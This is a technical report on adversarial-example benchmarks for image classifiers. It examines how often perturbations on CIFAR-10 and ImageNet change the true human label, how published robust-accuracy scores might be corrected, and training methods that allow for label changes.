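Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples will persist until networks accept as narrow a range of images for each class as people do, because a class that fills more of image space lies closer to every photograph. They confirmed that classes of lower dimension lie farther from random noise, and found the same pattern for distances from photographs in the class they tested. This could explain the remaining errors without label change, but it doesn't rule out some label change, since a nearby image that the network accepts as a deer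 may or may not look like one.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks guided by robust models can change people's answers on ImageNet photographs as well as on tiny images. They don't show how often this happens at 4/255. People needed perturbations about twice as long as the robust networks did for a similar effect. This suggests that at RobustBench's limit, a length of about 6, people would be affected roughly as much as those networks were at 3, the length they were trained to resist. Label changes would then be uncommon across the whole test set.

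Changed labels could still account for a noticeable share of the leading model's failures. On ImageNet, perturbations add only 16.7 percentage points to that model's error. If attacks changed the correct label of 3% of all test images and the model failed on every one, those images would make up nearly a fifth of the failures caused by perturbations. An attack also searches for whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, while Gaziv and colleagues assigned the target animals in advance.

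Other differences don't all support the same conclusion. The models in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with such networks were significantly worse at shifting people's answers towards a chosen class. But the nine animal classes in their study are easy to tell apart. ImageNet has a thousand classes, some of which differ only in small details, and a perturbation too weak to make a dog look like a frog might still blur the difference between two similar breeds. Many people couldn't judge such a change because they don't know the breeds.

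Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurements on nine ImageNet classes and found the same trend. The standard model's samples varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Samples from the most robust models covered a narrower range and began to show textures and parts of objects. The researchers describe no whole, recognisable animals, so the resemblance seems less complete than in the best CIFAR-10 cases.

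The share of invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 therefore can't simply be applied to ImageNet. Nor can it be applied to RobustBench's other CIFAR-10 ranking, which limits the ℓ2 length of perturbations. That limit is less than a third of the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255, so it probably allows fewer label changes. But an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, so the two limits may allow label changes in different images.

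A direct test would have the same people label the failures of an older and a newer ImageNet model at 4/255, along with the unperturbed photographs. To avoid the problem of unfamiliar breeds, the study could offer broader groups as labels or recruit people who know the classes. If attacks on the newer model changed the labels people give to more images in total, and not just to a larger share of its failures, that would support the idea that robust models increasingly err in the way people do.

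## How far published scores should be corrected

The 2024 CIFAR-10 leader is apparently the only leaderboard model for which people have examined every failure. Bartoldson and colleagues published a corrected score of 79.49% for it, with enough detail to calculate several others. Unless the text attributes a result to them, the calculations below are this report's own, based on their numbers.

### What the attack added

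Of the model's 2,629 errors, 632 occur without any attack, so the attack accounts for the other 1,997.

The human figure also mixes two kinds of error. An estimated accuracy of 90.46% means that the average person mislabelled about 954 of the 2,629 perturbed images, but the same people also mislabelled some of the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues write that accuracy was "25% lower" on the perturbed versions. This could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter of the earlier accuracy:

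| Average person, 2,629 images | If 25% means points | If 25% means a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the perturbed versions | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Accuracy on the originals | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Errors on the originals | about 297 | about 396 |
| Additional errors after the attack | about 657 | about 558 |

The first reading seems more likely, because researchers usually compare accuracies in percentage points. On that reading, the attack accounts for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points missing from the human estimate, and the other 3 come from images that people already found hard. On the second reading, the attack accounts for 5.6 points. Both estimates may be slightly too high, because the raters labelled the perturbed images before the originals and may have found the second round easier.

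It is also unclear whether the attack changed the 632 images that the model already got wrong, since it had no need to. If it left them alone, people saw the same picture twice in those cases, and the whole loss of human accuracy came from the other 1,997. A drop of 25 points over all the images would then be a drop of about 33 points on the images that changed, although the number of human errors caused by the attack would be the same.

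### One model under four rules

About 284 of the invalid images are deceptive, meaning that most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. They make up 11% of the model's errors. The other 443 or so invalid images are ambiguous. The model's score depends on what one does with each group:

| Rule | Correct / counted | Score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original label always stands | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.7% | Published |
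| The model gets credit for deceptive images | 7,655 / 10,000 | 76.5% | Arithmetic |
| All invalid images leave the test | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.5% | Published |
| Credit for deceptive images, ambiguous ones leave the test | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.1% | Arithmetic |

The last rule is closest to scoring by the human label. It raises the score by 6.4 points, but less than half of that gain comes from the model's answers matching people's. The rest comes from dropping images in which people saw no clear class.

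All the corrections probably go too far, because some of the invalid images were hard to recognise before the attack. Nobody has published how many. If the attack caused the same share of the invalid images as it did of the human errors, it caused about 425 to 500 of the 727 invalid images. Removing only those would give a score of about 77%, though this is a guess. Even with the most generous correction in the table, the model is wrong on a fifth of the images.

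### How much weight the human estimate can bear

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that removing the invalid images raises average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Some of this rise is automatic, because the raters' answers determine both which images are removed and how accurate the raters are scored to be.

Suppose three raters each label a random 80% of some perfectly clear images correctly, and a researcher keeps only the images that at least two of them got right. The raters' average on the remaining images rises to 85.7%, even though the removed images were just as clear. The actual rule was more complicated but had the same bias. Based on the published figures, the average person was right on about 83% of the valid images and 14% of the invalid ones. To avoid this bias, one group of people could identify the invalid images and another could provide the human score.

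Removal also barely changes the gap between the model and people, which is 16.8 points on the full test and 17.0 points afterwards. For readers who mainly want to know how far the model is from human performance, the two original scores are about as informative as the corrected ones.

The 90.46% estimate of human accuracy would fall by 0.7 points if people misclassified 1% of the 7,371 perturbed images that nobody labelled. More importantly, the attack targeted the model, not people. An attack on human vision would presumably find more images that people get wrong, so people's worst-case accuracy, the measure used for the model, would be below 90%. But the average also includes careless mistakes and individual raters' weaknesses. A vote among many raters would remove some of these errors and raise the figure.

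The count of 727 is also specific to one model and one attack. Fort expects the problem to grow as models become better aligned with human vision. If he is right, subtracting a fixed 7% from every model's errors would overcorrect the older entries. The affected images may also differ between models, since the easiest way to fool another network could be a different change to the same image.

### Corrections that lower the score

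The corrections so far can only raise the model's score, because they don't change any of its 7,371 successes. A full correction would also subtract any invariance errors among those successes.

Crediting the deceptive images adds 284 correct answers, but the score would return to 73.7% if only 284 of the 7,371 successes (3.9%) concealed an invariance error. No one has measured this share for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the method Tramèr and colleagues used is suited to simple digits.

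Crediting the model for deceptive images may also overstate its robustness, because it might still fail on another perturbation of the same photograph that leaves the horse clear. It might likewise fail on other perturbations of the removed images, so neither 76.5% nor 79.5% is an established robust accuracy under the human label.

### Repairing the test set

The easiest correction is to report a human score beside the original score. This keeps old results comparable and shows readers that 100% may be the wrong standard. But readers may treat the human score as a fixed upper limit, when it depends on the raters and on the model under attack.

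Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid from the benchmark. This works for the model that supplied the list, but it could distort a ranking. All 727 images on the list are ones their model got wrong, so removing them costs it nothing. Imagine a second model that scores one point higher and gets 300 of the 727 right:

| | Original model | Invented rival |
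|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 10,000 images | 7,371 (73.7%) | 7,471 (74.7%) |
| Correct among the 727 | 0 | 300 |
| Correct, 9,273 images left | 7,371 (79.5%) | 7,171 (77.3%) |

The rival goes from one point ahead to two points behind, but some of its 300 correct answers may have been on images that its own attack left perfectly recognisable. A fairer common list would come from several models, preferably ones outside the ranking.

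Making a separate list for every model instead would require a great deal of labelling. Bunzel gives an average robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, which means about 456,000 failures in total and, with ten raters per image, over 4.5 million judgments. Separate lists would also raise a model's score whenever the attack stopped at an invalid image, even if a valid failure existed nearby. To prevent this, the attack would have to continue until it found a failure that people accepted as valid or ran out of attempts.

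Relabelling keeps more information than removal, because the model gets credit for answering "dog" only if people see a dog. But it needs a strong majority for the new label, so it requires more raters. A machine judge would be cheaper, but GPT-4 gave the original label to only 44% of the perturbed images. In a small trial, adding a warning about attacks to the prompt improved its performance by about 5%. A current model might do better, but it would still be an image classifier with its own weaknesses, which an attack could exploit if the judge became part of the benchmark.

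A "no label" option, like the garbage class that Tramèr and colleagues use, would deal with the ambiguous images. The benchmark could exclude them or require models to decline to answer. Excluding them is simpler, because a benchmark that lets models decline needs a penalty to stop them from avoiding errors by declining too often. Both approaches require a cutoff for how many people must see no clear class, and the score depends on that cutoff.

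### Changing the budget

A smaller budget would prevent some label changes without any human labelling. Redgrave and Czajka evaluate their models at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They argue that robustness to the smallest perturbations matters most because people rarely notice them, and a perturbation nobody can see is also unlikely to change the label.

Reducing the perturbation budget has the drawback of making the test easier. It can only raise a model's score, and never above the model's accuracy on unperturbed images. For the 2024 leader, the score at any budget below 8/255 therefore lies between 73.71% and 93.68%. Reporting scores across the whole range of budgets lets readers use the largest budget at which they trust the labels, though the scores don't show which budget that is.

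Budgets could also vary from image to image. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that contrast largely determines how large a perturbation it takes to change an image's label. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, an attack turned low-contrast images into another class at budgets that left high-contrast images recognisable. This makes sense, because a faint outline takes less change to erase. A benchmark could measure contrast automatically and give low-contrast images a smaller budget.

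But the evidence for this is a set of printed pictures, with no data on what people saw in them. Contrast alone is also unlikely to be enough, since a high-contrast picture of an animal halfway between a dog and a horse might change class under a smaller perturbation than a low-contrast picture of a ship. And a separate budget for each image would still treat all perturbations of the same size alike, which is the problem Tramèr and colleagues describe.

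### Attacks that have to keep the label

Another approach is to measure the direction of a perturbation as well as its size. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They give each perturbation a "projected displacement", which is large if it moves an image a long way towards a change of class:

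$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

U(x) is the set of unsafe directions for image x, and ⟨δ,u⟩ is how far the perturbation δ moves the image along direction u. The divisor g(x,u) is how far the image can move in that direction before its label changes. The formula takes the largest ratio over all unsafe directions.

Suppose an image of a horse becomes an image of a deer after moving 10 units in some direction. A perturbation that moves it 8 units in that direction gets a value of at least 0.8. Random noise with a total length of 30 might move it only 1 unit in that direction and similarly little in the others, which would give a value near 0.1. A limit of 0.5 would forbid the first perturbation and allow the noise, even though the noise is much larger.

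Under this definition, the perturbations within a given limit form a convex set, so an attack can easily bring a perturbation back within the limit after each step. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to use the definition. In one of their examples, noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave a rose hip recognisable even when the largest change to a colour value is 240/255. Another perturbation with the same maximum turns the rose hip into something else, and the definition assigns it a higher value.

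The exact formula requires knowing where the true label changes, and benchmarks lack this information. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate unsafe directions using the directions from the test image to training images of other classes. An attacker might still make the horse look like a deer that doesn't resemble any particular deer in the training set. The method seems better suited to allowing large harmless changes than to guaranteeing that every small change is harmless.

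Learned measures of similarity are an alternative. They compare a neural network's internal responses to two images, and some are trained with human judgments. Muthukumar and colleagues report that their measure does about as well as DreamSim, a leading one, at separating changes that keep the label from changes that don't. They also note that attackers can fool all such measures. For example, an attack might find an image that looks quite different from the original to people but produces nearly the same response in the network.

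Addepalli and colleagues observed that at 16/255, attacks using the gradients of a robust model tend to add features of another class. They therefore tested with Square and Ray-S, two attacks that use only a model's outputs and whose perturbations seemed to leave the pictures recognisable. Their larger CIFAR-10 model classified 35.3% of images correctly under these two attacks and 26.6% under AutoAttack. Label change can't explain all of this difference of almost nine points, because attacks without gradients are also generally weaker. Testing only with such attacks may therefore exclude some real failures along with the invalid images.

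### Training that allows for label changes

If only the test were corrected, models would still learn from doubtful labels. In one example from Addepalli and colleagues, a frog perturbed by 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still trains the model to answer "frog". When they raised the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 16/255 for one standard method, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

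Their alternative, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, begins in the usual way and gradually increases the budget. For a final budget of 16/255, training changes once the budget reaches 12/255. From then on, the method alternates between two kinds of perturbed image:

- For images that should keep their label, the attack has to fool the model while staying close to the original on a learned similarity measure. The model learns to give the same answer as before.
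- For images that may have changed, the attack has no such restriction. The model learns to match a mixture of its answers to the original image and to an even more strongly perturbed one.

The target for the second kind is

$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat{\delta})$$

Here f gives the model's probabilities for each class, δ̂ is the stronger perturbation, and α is the weight on the original. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the original 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and the strongly perturbed version 10% and 80%. If α is 0.8, the target is 74% "frog" and 20% "deer". The model may then become less certain as the frog changes, which is closer to how people would respond.

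On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the method reached 58.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier method trained without extra data, and accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at 85.3%. On a smaller network, removing the similarity measure and the mixed targets lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. The researchers attribute a similar rise in a related test to the stronger attacks used in training. Another possible reason is that the model without the similarity measure and mixed targets learned to keep original labels that no longer fitted the images, which the usual score counts as correct.

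Addepalli and colleagues used the model's own predictions in place of human labels for the perturbed images, so their method can train a network to account for changes it already detects but not those it misses. They also assumed that perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and that labels begin to change only at larger budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues later found otherwise with a much more robust model. Perhaps the safe budget shrinks as attacks on better models become more effective on people.

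Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, did use human labels, on handwritten digits. They generated 500 altered digits with the method of Tramèr and colleagues and asked ten people to label them. They then trained a small network on these digits, on ordinary adversarial images, or on both. The last column below shows agreement with people on 100 altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand:

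| Training | Unperturbed digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once lost about 10 points against ordinary attacks and gained 13 on the altered digits, though standard training still did best on the altered digits. In a weighted average of the two scores, joint training scores highest when the altered digits have a weight between 43% and 90%. Each score is uncertain by several points because there were only 100 test images of each kind, and results also fluctuated during training.

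When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network on altered digits, its accuracy on unperturbed digits fell to 7.9% with labels from the algorithm that generated the altered digits, but stayed at 95.0% with human labels. The experiment was small and used an easy dataset, but it is a reason to be wary of automatic relabelling. Human labelling is hardly possible for the 2024 leader's 300 million training images.

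Redgrave and Czajka avoid relabelling by perturbing only the pixels outside each image's salient region during training. The map of that region comes from either a person's annotation or another network's gradients. If the map covers the horse, the attack can change only the background, so the original label should still fit. They report better accuracy on unperturbed images and equal or better robustness, with the largest gains at small perturbation budgets. But the maps can be wrong. For CIFAR-10, they came from a robust network and marked the pixels that made up half of its total gradient, which may not include everything a person would use.

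Rauter and colleagues also suggest that future papers on defences should report how models perform on images where the perturbation changes the correct label. For CIFAR-10, this would need a shared set of perturbed photographs, each with a clear new human label. Such a set would be expensive to make, but researchers could test every model on it, and it would finally provide some evidence about downward corrections.

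### Reading new results

A gain of two points means that a new model keeps the original label on 200 more images. Chance is unlikely to produce a gain that large, since the sampling error for the difference between two independent scores near 74% is about 1.2 points either way. But a better attack can remove two points, as happened to the MeanSparse version of the 2024 leader. Label changes could explain the whole gain only if attacks produced about 200 more invalid images against one model than against the other. This is possible, since the only known count is 727, but it would be a large difference between two similar networks.

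Accuracy without an attack is also worth checking. Wu and colleagues' transformer scores 1.3 points higher than the 2024 leader under AutoAttack, but it is 2.1 points more accurate on unperturbed images. The attack lowers its accuracy by 20.8 points and the leader's by 20.0. Its higher score therefore comes from making fewer mistakes on unperturbed images, not from losing less accuracy to the attack. Robust models can still improve in this way, because the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel average 93.65% on unperturbed images, 5.85 points below the best standard model.

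A score near 90% would be harder to interpret. The model would make about 1,000 errors, and if attacks on it still produced around 700 invalid images, most of those errors could be on images in which people no longer see the original class. Further gains might then come mainly from learning to ignore changes that people see as altering the class. A score well above 90% wouldn't prove that this had happened, since attacks on that model might produce fewer invalid images. But it would be unreasonable to call such a score better without asking people to judge the images the model got right as well as those it got wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues go further, writing that perfect robust accuracy under these norms may be neither achievable nor desirable.

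Rescoring with human labels can only lower a certified score, because the guaranteed answer is wrong if any perturbation within the budget changes the label, as happened with the certified MNIST model. But a certificate at 8/255 also covers every smaller budget, so a reader who trusts the labels only up to 2/255 can still rely on it for perturbations up to that size.
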